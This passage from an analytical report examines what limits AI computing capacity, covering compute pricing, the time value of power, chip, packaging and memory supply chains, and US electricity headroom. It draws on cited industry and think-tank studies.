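Pyltsov and Zeng (2026), in *Locational Marginal Pricing of Compute*, modelled a small market in which such prices arise. Three data centres, each rated at 25 MW, sit on a standard test grid with 30 connection points. They serve three kinds of language model request: conversations that need quick replies, work by AI agents, and offline jobs that can wait. Users bid for the service, and an optimiser chooses which requests to accept, where to run them and which power plants to use. It maximises the value of the accepted requests minus the cost of supplying them, with a heavy penalty for cutting off other electricity customers.

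Leaving out a small routing cost, the price of one more request is

price = E × (ν + μ_P) + A × μ_G.

E is the energy the request uses, including its share of the energy for cooling and for spare GPUs kept ready for busy moments, and A is the GPU time it takes up. ν is the local price of electricity, and μ_P and μ_G are the shadow prices of the site's power limit and its GPUs. When the site has power and chips to spare, both shadow prices are zero and a request costs little more than its electricity. At the busiest hour of a normal day, the price of a conversation is $0.007 per million tokens.

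Pyltsov and Zeng then imposed three six-hour shortages on one of the sites. The table shows the results at the busiest hour for the region that site serves.

| Event at the site | Electricity price ($/MWh) | Conversation price ($/million tokens) | Loss of value ($/day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57 | 0.007 | 0 |
| 60 percent of GPUs fail | 55 | 0.400 | 75,500 |
| Power limit falls from 25 to 10 MW | 56 | 0.316 | 34,500 |
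| Grid lines to the site fall to 30 percent of their rating | 2,413 | 0.270 | 5,030 |

The cut in site power raises the price of a conversation about 45-fold but barely changes the price of electricity, because the grid has plenty of cheap electricity and the site can't take any more of it. Electricity prices therefore don't reflect this shortage, but local prices do reflect a shortage of grid line capacity.

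Prices rise only in the hours when the other two sites have no room for the displaced work. In other hours, losing capacity at one site barely affects users. Conversations from this region have to stay at the local site to meet their time limit, so their price reflects whatever is scarce there. Agent and offline requests can move, and they fill the GPUs at the other sites. Their prices then mostly reflect GPU scarcity at those sites, even when the original problem is a power line at the local one.

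Pyltsov and Zeng call the model a toy example. It clears each hour separately, so it can't postpone work to a later hour. Its prices cover only the short-run cost of using equipment, not the cost of building it, which is the larger part of the cost of AI computing.

### The value of getting power sooner

A limit also has a value in time. Newkirk and colleagues estimated it by comparing four ways to power an AI training site:

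- Solar panels and batteries that supply alternating current (AC), the form the grid uses.
- Solar panels and batteries that supply direct current (DC) throughout the site.
- An off-grid natural gas plant with diesel backup.
- A connection to the grid.

Solar panels, batteries and chips all work on direct current (DC). The DC design therefore needs no inverters, which turn direct current into alternating current (AC), and loses less energy on the way to the chips. It costs 18 percent less than the AC design on average, a saving of about 9 cents per kilowatt-hour. For a site with 100,000 GPUs in West Texas, power costs 27 cents per kilowatt-hour with DC and 33 cents with AC, so the DC design saves $570 million over the life of the project.

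On energy costs alone, the grid is usually the cheapest of the four, and gas beats solar for large sites in most places. Solar costs depend more on the cloudiest five-day stretch than on average sunshine, because batteries have to power the site through it. A site in Colorado and one in northern California get about the same sunlight over a year, but solar power costs 21 cents at the Colorado site and 61 cents at the foggier California site.

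Newkirk and colleagues then add the computing that a company forgoes while it waits:

speed-adjusted cost of energy = PV(capital cost + operating cost + value of lost compute) / PV(electricity delivered).

PV stands for present value, calculated at a discount rate of 7 percent a year. The value of lost compute is the number of idle GPU-hours before the site opens, multiplied by $2.40, the hourly market price of renting an H100.

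A rough calculation shows why the added term matters so much. Suppose a developer can have solar power at 27 cents per kilowatt-hour in two years or grid power at 6 cents in five. A GPU's share of average server power is about 0.91 kW, so solar costs an extra 19 cents an hour, or about $1,700 a year per GPU. A developer who waits the three extra years for grid power forgoes about $63,000 per GPU. Ignoring cooling and discounting, the extra cost of solar would take about 37 years to reach that amount.

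| Power supply | Time to build or connect | Share of US locations where it is cheapest | Share if gas takes 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| DC solar and batteries | 2 years | 85% | 56% |
| Grid connection | 2.5 to 5 years | 15% | 9% |
| Gas with diesel backup | 4 years | almost none | 35% |
| AC solar and batteries | 2 years | none | none |

These results cover the continental United States and assume 100,000 GPUs powered at least 99 percent of the time. The grid is the best choice where connection is quick and either power is cheap or sunshine is poor. Maine has the country's shortest connection times and weak sun, while East Texas and Georgia have three-year waits and industrial power below 6 cents per kilowatt-hour. Gas is rarely the best choice on the slower timeline because places with cheap gas tend to have cheap grid electricity too. If a gas plant could open in three years, gas would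 be the best choice in much of the upper Midwest, the Appalachian Basin and the Pacific Northwest.

The same method shows what reliability is worth. Raising a site's uptime from 90 to 99 percent is worth about 20 cents per kilowatt-hour in additional computing. That exceeds the cost of the extra panels and batteries in every climate zone Newkirk and colleagues tested except Seattle's. Raising it further to 99.9 percent is not worth the cost anywhere, because the additional computing is worth only about a tenth as much.

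Some of the assumptions favour solar. Newkirk and colleagues assume that developers can acquire land without delay, although a solar site of this size needs hundreds or thousands of acres. Some of the protective equipment for large DC systems is not yet on the market, so a developer might have to use the more expensive AC design. Other assumptions favour the grid, because their grid price leaves out the cost of new substations and lines.

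The value of a GPU-hour matters more. Newkirk and colleagues calculate the value at which a company would be indifferent between DC solar and the grid. The median across locations is $1.61, with a range from under $1 in the sunniest regions to over $4 in the cloudiest. They regard $2.40 as a floor, since a company that got less from its own chips could rent them out instead. But the formula counts the full rent as lost for every hour of delay, which assumes the chips are already bought and sitting idle, so it overstates the loss for a developer who orders and pays for them later.

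*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment think tank, models the value of a 100 MW data centre over 12 years, plus what it would be worth at the end. In the model, a one-year delay costs an American site about $543 million, or roughly 5.5 percent of its value. That is less than a quarter of a year's revenue at full capacity, which the model puts at nearly $200 million a month. The loss is limited because most of the revenue arrives later instead of disappearing, and the largest expense, the chips, usually comes near the end of construction.

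| Change to a 100 MW American site | Loss of value ($ million) |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | 543 |
| Electricity price doubles | 441 |
| State tax incentives end | 338 |
| Three-month delay | 178 |
| Moderate tariffs on servers | 172 |

By this estimate, a company should be willing to pay double the usual price of electricity to open a year earlier. That extra money is worth spending only on whichever item would otherwise be ready last.

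Both studies conclude that time matters more than the price of energy, but they value time very differently. At $2.40 per GPU-hour, a 100 MW site that can run roughly 76,300 H100s would lose $1.6 billion in a year of delay. That is about three times Carnegie's figure of $543 million, which comes to about 81 cents per GPU-hour for the same number of GPUs. At that value, the grid would beat DC solar in more than half of the locations that Newkirk and colleagues modelled. The comparison is rough, since Carnegie's site has newer chips and the two models cover different periods. Even so, the 85 percent figure depends heavily on treating a delayed GPU-hour as a lost one. That assumption is most reasonable for a company that already has the chips or would fall behind competitors by opening late.

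Carnegie's researchers consider their estimates tentative because companies keep much of the relevant data private. In their model, a 5 percent rise in revenue from stronger demand adds about 8.5 percent to the site's value, which is more than a year's delay takes away.

### When one input can replace another

Economists have long objected that real producers don't use inputs in fixed proportions. When the price of an input rises, they use less of it and more of something else, so applying Leontief's tables literally will give wrong predictions, as Econlib's *Wassily Leontief* explains. Data-centre operators can also substitute by buying chips that do more work per watt, running chips below full power, or using batteries to cover peaks that a small grid connection can't supply.

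Better software can also save power. *Position* compares measurements of language models with about 65 billion parameters, in which storing the model's numbers in 4 bits instead of 16 cut the energy per token from about 3.5 joules to 1.2. The measurements come from different test set-ups, so the ratio is approximate. At the 80 MW site in the earlier token example, this saving would raise the power ceiling from 23 million tokens per second to about 67 million, but the site's physical effective compute would not change. In Leontief's terms, the energy coefficient for a token is lower, and the minimum still applies.

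Operators can also get more output from the same power by accepting slower responses. In Pyltsov and Zeng's model, a GPU that handles more requests at once produces more tokens and uses less energy per token, but every user waits longer. A minimum calculated for one response time therefore understates what the site could produce if users accepted longer waits.

A standard way to allow for substitution is the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function. For two inputs X₁ and X₂, with weights w and 1 − w,

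Y = [w X₁^r + (1 − w) X₂^r]^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1/σ.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. As σ approaches zero, the formula approaches the smaller of the two inputs, which is the strict minimum. Suppose chips would allow 100 units of compute and power would allow 50, with equal weights. At an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1 and

Y = 1 / (0.5/100 + 0.5/50) = 66.7.

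| Elasticity of substitution | Output from inputs of 100 and 50 |
|---|---|
| 0 (strict minimum) | 50 |
| 0.1 | 54.0 |
| 0.25 | 60.6 |
| 0.5 | 66.7 |
| 1 | 70.7 |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 75 |

Substitution also changes the shadow prices. Under the strict minimum, one more unit of power adds 1 unit of output and one more unit of chips adds none. At an elasticity of 0.5, power adds 0.89 and chips add 0.22, so extra chips are worth something, but still less than extra power.

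Whether 0.5 is realistic for chips and power depends on how chips behave when power is short. For 100 units of chips to produce 66.7 units of output, each chip would have to do two-thirds of its normal work on half its normal power. In the study of power caps described earlier, Meta's planners found that total performance peaked when each GPU ran at 80 percent of its maximum power. Spreading the same supply over more GPUs would have lowered the total. Adding chips therefore made up for limited power only over a narrow range, whereas in the CES formula every extra chip increases output. A constant elasticity of 0.5 would probably overstate what idle chips can contribute at a site with a severe power shortage.

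Batteries can cover a short peak or an agreed cut in grid supply, but a training run draws nearly constant power for months. A battery can therefore replace only the part of a grid connection that the site needs for a few hours. Panels and batteries replace each other more easily within a solar plant. Newkirk and colleagues found that designs of nearly equal cost (within about 1 percent) differed by 5 to 7 percent in component size.

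### Rising costs instead of a fixed limit

Economic models of AI often let money overcome physical limits at an increasing price. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a model of how investment in AI affects the world economy, and it uses "effective compute" in the algorithmic sense. It has no separate limits for grid connections, transformers or permits. Instead, the cost of new computing rises with the speed of expansion. If x is the computing capacity added in a year as a fraction of the existing stock, GATE's formula multiplies the normal cost by

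[(1 + a x)^χ − 1] / (χ a x),

where a sets the size of the effect and χ sets how steeply it grows. Epoch AI considers values of χ above 2. With a = 1 and χ = 3, chosen here for illustration, adding 50 percent to the stock in a year costs 1.6 times the normal price per unit. Doubling the stock costs 2.3 times the normal price, and tripling it costs 4.3 times. A buyer with enough money can always expand faster. Under a strict minimum, spending more on chips adds no running compute until the binding limit loosens.

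GATE does include one physical ceiling, for heat:

usable compute = Q / (Q/C_L + 1),

where Q is the stock of compute and C_L is the ceiling. Usable compute is close to Q when the stock is small and levels off near C_L when it is very large. With a stock of 100 and a ceiling of 50, it is 33.3. This is exactly half the CES result of 66.7, since the two formulas differ only by a factor of two. That factor puts them on opposite sides of the strict minimum of 50. GATE's curve treats a nearby ceiling as an obstacle even before the stock reaches it, while the CES function lets the larger input compensate for the smaller.

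Epoch AI sets the heat ceiling, C_L, at 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP per year, based on the best efficiency it thinks conventional chips could reach and 1 percent of the solar energy Earth receives. An H100 performs up to about 3 × 10²² FLOP per year, so the ceiling equals the output of almost 7 quadrillion H100s. The ceiling has little to do with cooling at a particular site, and it has no practical effect on forecasts for the next few years, when a shortage of substations or cooling equipment could leave chips idle.

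GATE's rising costs suit a global forecast over many years, because different limits bind at different sites and companies can pay to move chips or to build factories and power plants. A strict minimum is a better approximation for one site over months, when its equipment and permits are fixed and its chips already run near their best power setting.

For longer periods, a forecaster can keep the minimum but has to update its coefficients, as Leontief did for labour. If hardware efficiency improves by 40 percent a year, as Epoch AI estimates, converting a power limit into compute with last year's coefficient understates what new chips could do by nearly 30 percent. The quickest of the four new sources of power that Newkirk and colleagues compared takes two years, so a site that runs out of power today can do little to replace it before then, unless it can rent turbines or move its chips elsewhere.

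## Chips: how much computing hardware exists

AI chips work for several years, so the chip limit depends on past deliveries as well as current production. At the end of year t it is

K(t) = K(t − 1) + D(t) − R(t),

where K is the stock of chips, D is the year's deliveries and R is the year's retirements. All three terms are in H100-equivalents.

*Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, three times the total a year earlier. The stock therefore began 2025 at about 6.7 million and grew by about 13.3 million. Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips. If owners had scrapped a hypothetical tenth of the opening stock, the stock would have been 6.7 + 13.3 − 0.7 = 19.3 million at the end of 2025.

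According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. At that rate, 2026 would add about 33 million H100-equivalents to the 20 million that existed at the start of the year, for a total of about 53 million. Epoch AI also reports that total capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, and the same growth in 2026 would bring the stock to 52 million. Both results are rough projections from past growth. Most of the estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* have a 90 percent range that spans a factor of two. Nvidia is also between chip generations, and Epoch AI notes that it had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of its July quarter.

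The growth rate also depends on how one measures speed. Epoch AI has built a second index that accounts for memory and communication between chips, both of which matter when AI agents run for long periods. By that index, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in one year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold over the same year.

Not every country can draw on the whole global stock of chips. Epoch AI uses customs records to estimate that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. Comparing the global stock with American power supplies would therefore overstate the American chip limit by more than a third.

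### Made, delivered, installed and switched on

Some finished chips have not reached a customer, so no data centre can use them yet. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025, probably for Chinese customers once exports were approved.

In its sales figures, Epoch AI aims to count chips that are delivered and ready to install. Installation then takes time. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that it needed about three months between delivery and first revenue, and by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. Nvidia sells many chips to server makers, so it may record a sale before the chips reach a data centre.

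Of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were running if chips take one quarter to go from sale to operation, and about 12 million if they take two. It subtracts recent sales from the total rather than counting running machines. The other 4 to 8 million therefore include chips being shipped or tested as well as any that lacked power, so the gap is a poor measure of how many GPUs are idle for that last reason.

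The chip limit should count all delivered chips, whether or not they have been installed. The hypothetical site from earlier has 100,000 H100s and a grid connection that can run 76,300 of them. If an analyst counted only the running GPUs, the chip limit would also be 76,300. Chips and grid would appear to be tied, and the developer might order more chips even though 23,700 were already idle. Counting only running chips would make chips look like a binding limit at every site, because a running chip has by definition met every other requirement.

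A small deduction is fair for chips still within a normal installation period. Sales in the last quarter of 2025 were roughly 4 million H100-equivalents, so if installation takes four weeks, about 1.2 million, or 6 percent of the stock, would not yet be in use.

### Chip supply is itself a minimum

Almost every leading AI chip passes through Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes chips to other companies' designs. Huawei, the main exception, uses a separate supply chain and made about 6 percent of AI chips in 2025. The number of chips that manufacturers can finish in a given period depends on logic dies (the parts that do the arithmetic), packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM):

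N = min(W × d / k, P × q, M / m).

- W is the number of leading-edge wafers available for AI chips, d the number of working dies per wafer and k the number of dies in each chip.
- P is the number of wafers that the packaging lines can process, and q the number of good packages from each.
- M is the supply of HBM in gigabytes, and m the amount in each chip.

These yields affect one another, because a failed package can ruin good dies and memory. Epoch AI assumes that a chip enters packaging about eight weeks before its sale, so a packaging shortage in June would reduce sales in August.

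The limit that each component set on AI chip output in 2025 can be estimated from the share of its supply that AI chips used. Epoch AI calculated these shares for Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon combined. If actual output is 100 and used 90 percent of packaging capacity, the full capacity would have allowed an output of about 111 (100 / 0.9).

| Component | Share used by the four designers in 2025 | Output it would allow (actual output = 100) |
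|---|---|---|
| Advanced packaging | over 90% | under 111 |
| High-bandwidth memory | over 90% | under 111 |
| Leading-edge logic wafers | about 12% | about 830 |

Packaging and memory were therefore the tight limits that year. The figure for wafers is theoretical, since phone and computer makers had contracts for most of them. The last few percent of packaging and memory probably went to other buyers too. Epoch AI puts the chance that the four designers used the entire supply at about zero for packaging and 5 percent for memory.

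### Wafers and lithography machines

Wafers became scarce within a year of that 12 percent, because demand moved to TSMC's 3-nanometre manufacturing process. Most AI chips sold in 2025 came from the older 5-nanometre family, but Nvidia's Vera Rubin and Google's TPUv7 use 3-nanometre, as do many phone chips. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that TSMC's 3-nanometre lines ran at about 70 percent of capacity in early 2025 and around 100 percent from late that year. TSMC has at times pushed them past their planned capacity by postponing maintenance.

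Epoch AI estimates wafer counts from revenue because TSMC doesn't publish them. In the last quarter of 2025, TSMC earned $8.01 billion from 3-nanometre wafers. At an assumed $20,000 each, that is about 400,000 wafers, and dividing by TSMC's 90 percent share of the market gives about 445,000 worldwide. The same method gives 271,000 for the first quarter, so production rose by nearly two-thirds in nine months, and the production lines still reached full capacity.

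GPUs also have to share these wafers with central processing units (CPUs), which AI agents need because they spend much of their time browsing and running ordinary software. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that the company was working with customers to divide wafers between CPUs, GPUs and other AI chips.

A chip factory (a "fab") needs extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines to print the finest patterns on a wafer, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. It shipped 44 of the standard type in 2025 and plans about 65 in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026) calculates that the company's expansion plans imply about 85 in 2027 and 110 in 2028. ASML said in October that even this expansion would not fully meet demand.

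TSMC, by contrast, said in July that it saw no bottlenecks to its own expansion because it plans with its tool suppliers well in advance. Both statements can be true, since TSMC, as the largest customer, may have secured its machines while memory makers and rival fabs wait for theirs.

Existing fabs can also get more from the machines they have. ASML sells upgrades for older machines, and its next model will process up to 260 wafers an hour instead of 230, a 13 percent gain that needs no extra floor space. However, a wafer passes through lithography many times, so faster exposure raises a fab's output only if its other equipment keeps up.

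### Packaging

The main packaging method is TSMC's Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate, or CoWoS. TSMC doesn't disclose its capacity, and Epoch AI relies on analysts' estimates.

| End of year | CoWoS capacity (wafers per month) |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 |
| 2026 (forecast) | 90,000–110,000 |

Capacity grew almost fivefold in the two years to the end of 2025. If it rises steadily through 2026, the lines will process about 1.6 times as many wafers as in 2025. Epoch AI finds that performance per chip has also grown about 1.6-fold a year. Multiplying the two gives about 2.6, close to the 2.5-fold growth in computing power sold. The match is partly luck, because newer chips tend to need larger packages, so fewer fit on a wafer. But it suggests that better chips and more chips have contributed about equally to recent growth.

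Accounts differ on how tight packaging is now. In May, CNAS cited the research firm SemiAnalysis, which called CoWoS "tight but easing" as memory and wafers became scarcer. CNAS also noted a packaging shortage that had reportedly led analysts to cut their forecast of Google's 2026 chip production from four million to three million. Two months later, Wei said that packaging was so tight that it limited his customers' growth. His statement deserves more weight because it is more recent, his company runs the packaging lines, and he made it while welcoming a competing packaging technology that might take some of the work.

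The shortage affects buyers differently. Nvidia holds about 60 percent of CoWoS packaging capacity for 2026 and 2027, according to the energy newsletter On Energy. A smaller chip designer can therefore run out of packaging while Nvidia is waiting for memory.

### High-bandwidth memory

Samsung, SK hynix and Micron make most of the world's HBM, a fast kind of memory. Micron put the market at about $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. HBM competes for factory space with DRAM, the ordinary working memory in phones and computers. A gigabyte of HBM takes three to four times as many wafers as a gigabyte of DRAM, so a production line switched to HBM makes only a quarter to a third as much memory. CNAS reports that some DRAM prices rose by more than 600 percent in 2025.

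SK hynix (2026) reported an operating margin of 80 percent for the third quarter of 2026, and long-term contracts for more than half of its production capacity in 2027 and 2028. On its earnings call, it described its DRAM and HBM as effectively sold out through 2029, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* (2026). That claim includes orders still under discussion, so it is partly a forecast. The company has almost half of the HBM market and says demand is twice what it can deliver, according to Mediafax's *Cererea pentru cipurile AI este de două ori mai mare decât oferta* (2026).

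The theory of shadow prices predicts margins like these for the owner of a scarce input, but they are a poor way to compare how scarce different inputs are. TSMC's gross margin was 67.7 percent in the second quarter, and Wei joked that he envied a memory company's 86 percent. He also said TSMC chooses not to raise prices four- or fivefold, because its customers could not survive it. TSMC's wafers may be as scarce as memory but priced below what the market would pay.

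### Why a new fab takes years

CNAS says a fab takes two to four years to build, and sometimes longer. Much of that time goes into the clean room, where a speck of dust can destroy a chip. TSMC has finished the building for its second Arizona fab and is moving machines in, but it doesn't expect volume production until the third quarter of 2027, according to udn's *整理包／「掌握每一個機會」產業景氣風向球 台積電法說會八大重點一次看* (2026). TSMC's Wei said it takes five to seven years to develop a new generation of technology, build the capacity and reach high volume.

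Packaging lines are quicker to add because the wiring that joins a processor to its memory is much coarser than the transistors on a die. They don't need EUV machines, and they cost less. TSMC's budget for 2026 is $60 to $64 billion, of which 70 to 80 percent goes to advanced manufacturing processes and 10 to 20 percent to packaging, testing, mask-making and other items.

Chip output in 2026 therefore depends on what manufacturers decided to build two or three years ago. TSMC and the main memory makers spent less on new capacity in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, even though ChatGPT had already set off a rush for AI chips. They had reason to be cautious, because during the shortages after the pandemic customers had ordered the same chips twice to be sure of getting them, and manufacturers who expanded to meet those orders ended up with idle production lines. Wei said in July that he believes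 each customer's forecast, but that together the forecasts exceed real demand.

TSMC now checks the buildings, locations and racks of its customers' data centres so that its chips don't end up in storage. This makes the chip limit depend on the other five. CNAS points out that companies expecting a power shortage order fewer chips, which gives manufacturers less reason to expand. If the power then arrives sooner than expected, the chips to use it may be years away.

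The shortage of 3-nanometre wafers should ease in stages. New fabs are due in Taiwan in the first half of 2027, the United States in the second half, and Japan in 2028, according to Wccftech's *TSMC Is Pouring $56 Billion Into New Fabs*. In the meantime, TSMC is converting 5-nanometre equipment to make 3-nanometre chips. It also expects to more than double its capacity for the next generation, 2-nanometre chips, during 2027.

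### What is likely to bind towards 2030

Manufacturers expect the shortages to end at different times. In April 2026, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that wafer supply would not meet demand until 2027. ASML's customers expect demand for their chips to exceed supply through at least 2028. SK hynix expects the memory shortage to last through 2030 because the newest processes are difficult and new plants take a long time to build. TSMC promises its customers enough CoWoS packaging but has given no date.

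AI's supply of memory also has the least room to grow at other buyers' expense. If AI computing power sold keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, and better chips provide 1.6-fold of that, the number of chips has to grow by about 56 percent a year. If wafer output grew by 30 percent a year, the rate at which ASML plans to expand, AI's share of leading-edge wafers would have to rise by a fifth each year, from 12 percent in 2025 to about 30 percent in 2030. This calculation understates the wafer constraint, since newer chips tend to contain more silicon and the 3-nanometre lines are already full. Still, AI companies can keep getting more wafers for a long time by outbidding phone makers.

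They can't do the same with HBM, because AI chips already use nearly all of it. HBM production would have to grow by at least 56 percent a year, and faster if each chip carries more memory, as successive generations have. Memory makers could convert more DRAM lines to HBM, but AI already accounts for most DRAM demand, and each gigabyte of HBM gained this way means three or four fewer gigabytes of DRAM. The industry also can't count on denser memory, because improvements in density have stalled over the past decade.

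Memory is therefore the most likely limit within the chip chain towards 2030, with lithography machines next. Demand is the weak point in this forecast. SK hynix profits when customers believe memory will stay scarce, and the memory industry has a long record of shortages that ended in gluts. The number of sizeable producers has fallen from more than 20 in the 1990s to three today. Wei expects strong demand until 2029 or 2030 but said he could not rule out a dip before then.

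### How long old chips stay in use

Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reports that the median time from the release of a leading chip to the publication of the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5 years for individual designs. This is one measure of how long a design stays useful for the most demanding work. Owners can keep using the chips afterwards to train smaller models or answer users' queries.

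Chip lifetimes hardly affect the current stock because so much of it is new. If cumulative sales grow by a factor of g every year and each chip lasts L years, a fraction g^(−L) of all chips ever sold have reached the end of their lives.

| Yearly growth in cumulative sales | Share retired if chips last 4 years | Share retired if chips last 6 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| 2-fold | 6.3% | 1.6% |
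| 1.3-fold | 35% | 21% |

At the growth rate of 2025, the stock of chips is almost the same size whether chips last four years or six. If growth slowed to 30 percent a year and stayed there, a forecast that ignored retirements would overstate the stock by about a quarter if chips last six years, and by more than half if they last four.

Owners decide when to retire a chip based on which input is scarcest. At a site short of power, old chips are worth removing early, because replacing H100s with GB200s gives about 75 percent more compute per megawatt of IT power. When new chips are scarce, working old ones are worth keeping. Rents for the H100, a 2023 chip, are higher than they were several years ago, and Meta plans to run some of its older data centres for longer than it had intended because it can't buy new servers fast enough to meet demand.

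## Electricity: generation from the grid and on site

The electricity limit is the generating capacity that data centres can rely on at the hours they need it, divided by the power each GPU requires. Power is harder to supply on winter evenings, when demand is high and solar panels produce nothing. The lines and substations that carry power to a site belong to a separate limit, the grid connection.

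### Firm capacity and headroom

A power plant's nameplate capacity is the most it can generate. To estimate how much of that capacity will be available when supplies are tightest, grid planners multiply it by the plant's effective load carrying capability (ELCC). *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a 2025 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists the values used by PJM, which runs the largest American grid: 95 percent for nuclear, 84 for coal, 78 for gas, 34 for onshore wind and 13 for solar. Gas scores below coal because its fuel supply has failed during winter storms. At 13 percent, the record 30 GW of solar that developers built in the United States in 2024 counts as about 4 GW of firm capacity.

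US nameplate generating capacity grew by 172 GW after 2010, to 1,318 GW. The growth disappeared when CSIS adjusted the national total for reliability using PJM's values for each type of generator, because wind and solar, which receive lower values, had replaced coal. The adjustment is rough, since each grid operator has its own values.

Batteries lose firm value as their number grows. A four-hour battery helps in shortages that last up to four hours. Once a grid has enough batteries to cover those, the remaining danger comes from longer shortages, and another four-hour battery adds little. Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026), in *US Grid Constraints*, a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis, include this effect when they calculate how much new load a region can take:

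headroom = accredited supply − peak demand − required reserve.

Accredited supply is the sum of every plant's nameplate capacity after these deductions. PJM's auction for 2027/28 secured 134,478 MW, about 6,517 MW short of its requirement. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that grids across the country gain only about 15 GW of accredited capacity a year, and that headroom, already close to zero, turns negative by 2027. A grid with negative headroom still runs normally on most days, but its reserve is smaller than planners want, and each new data centre raises the risk that the operator will have to cut power to some customers.

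### How much power AI needs

Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need 30 GW of power, which is comparable to New York State's peak demand. The IT power of the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

According to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, newer figures published by the International Energy Agency (IEA) in November 2026 put total data-centre capacity at about 120 GW. The agency expects another 120 GW by 2030, three-quarters of it for AI. The IEA also tracks 93 large AI sites by satellite. Their capacity rose from under 2 GW to 17 GW in two years and should reach about 50 GW when the sites are complete.

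IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, from April, projected that data center electricity use would grow from 485 million MWh in 2025 to 950 million in 2030. The November outlook raised the 2030 figure to 1,000 million, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. That is an average draw of 114 GW, a little under half of the 240 GW of capacity the agency expects by then.

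Projections for the United States are much higher. Anthropic estimated in 2025 that American AI would need at least 50 GW by 2028. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect developers to add 21 GW of data-centre capacity in 2026 and 84 GW in 2030. If annual additions grow by a constant percentage between those years, the United States alone would add about 215 GW from 2027 to 2030, nearly twice the IEA's projection for the whole world.

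Much of the difference comes from what the two forecasts measure. SemiAnalysis builds its forecast from chip demand and individual buildings, and assumes that on-site plants will supply the power that the grid can't. The IEA lowers its outlook to allow for shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment, so its projection is already a forecast of effective compute, in gigawatts. Comparing it with the electricity supply can't reveal a shortage, because the agency has removed the demand it thinks suppliers will fail to meet.

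Chip deliveries provide a separate check. At the growth rate of recent years, manufacturers would deliver about 33 million H100-equivalents in 2026. If the United States receives its usual 72 percent, all as GB200s, those chips would need 24 to 28 GW at the site boundary, depending on PUE. American grids gain only 15 GW of firm capacity a year, and other customers need part of that. The IEA expects total American electricity use to grow by close to 2 percent a year to 2030, more than twice the rate of the past decade.

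### Sources of new supply

In a second SemiAnalysis report, *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) put the cost of an on-site gas plant at about $5 billion per gigawatt of IT power. The table combines figures from both SemiAnalysis reports with nuclear figures from CSIS and solar figures from Newkirk and colleagues. These sources use different assumptions, so small differences between rows mean little.

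| Source | Time until it supplies power | Cost | Scale in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare grid capacity | Depends on the connection | 7 to 8 cents per kWh | Close to zero nationally |
| Large gas turbines | At least 4 years | $5 billion per GW of IT power on site | Under 10 GW a year of new gas plants on the grid in 2026 and 2027 |
| Engines and fuel cells | 1 to 2 years, on developers' schedules | $5 billion per GW of IT power on site | One engine maker plans output of 10 GW a year by 2030 |
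| Solar with batteries | 2 years | 27 cents per kWh in West Texas | 30 GW of solar added in 2024 |
| Restarted reactors | By 2028 | No comparable figure | About 2.2 GW at three plants |
| New reactors | Around 2030 for the first few | Unproven | Small before the mid-2030s |

**Existing plants.** Some regions still have spare capacity, which is the cheapest supply. Keeping old coal plants open also helps, because a grid operator has to replace a closing plant before it can promise power to a new customer. The coal fleet had 188 GW at the end of 2024, and forecasters had expected 70 to 100 GW of it to close by 2035. At PJM's capacity rating for coal, keeping 10 GW open preserves 8.4 GW of firm capacity, more than half of what the country's grids gain in a year. However, about 70 percent of the fleet is at least 40 years old, so CSIS expects the delayed closures to happen close together from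 the mid-2030s.

**Large gas turbines.** The largest turbines produce roughly 400 MW each. In a combined-cycle plant, their exhaust heat also makes steam for a second turbine, so the plant gets more electricity from the same gas. These plants take four to six years from planning to operation in some regions.

Orders for gas turbines rose by 70 percent in 2025, according to the IEA. Delivery used to take about 18 months. In June 2026, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues put the wait at three to four years, while *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter's summary of the agency's April report, gives five years. By September, the manufacturers' earliest open delivery slots were after 2030.

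A buyer who wants a turbine sooner can take over another customer's place in the queue. In the clearest public example, the buyer paid 16 percent more than the fixed price for a turbine, or 46 percent more with all costs included, to get delivery within a couple of years. Some sellers are speculators who ordered turbines without a site for them, and others have projects that failed.

American developers added more than 220 GW of gas plants from 2001 to 2005, an average of 44 GW a year, which is much faster than they are building now. Turbine factories could expand to supply that many turbines again, but any company that pays for the expansion has to believe that orders will outlast the AI boom.

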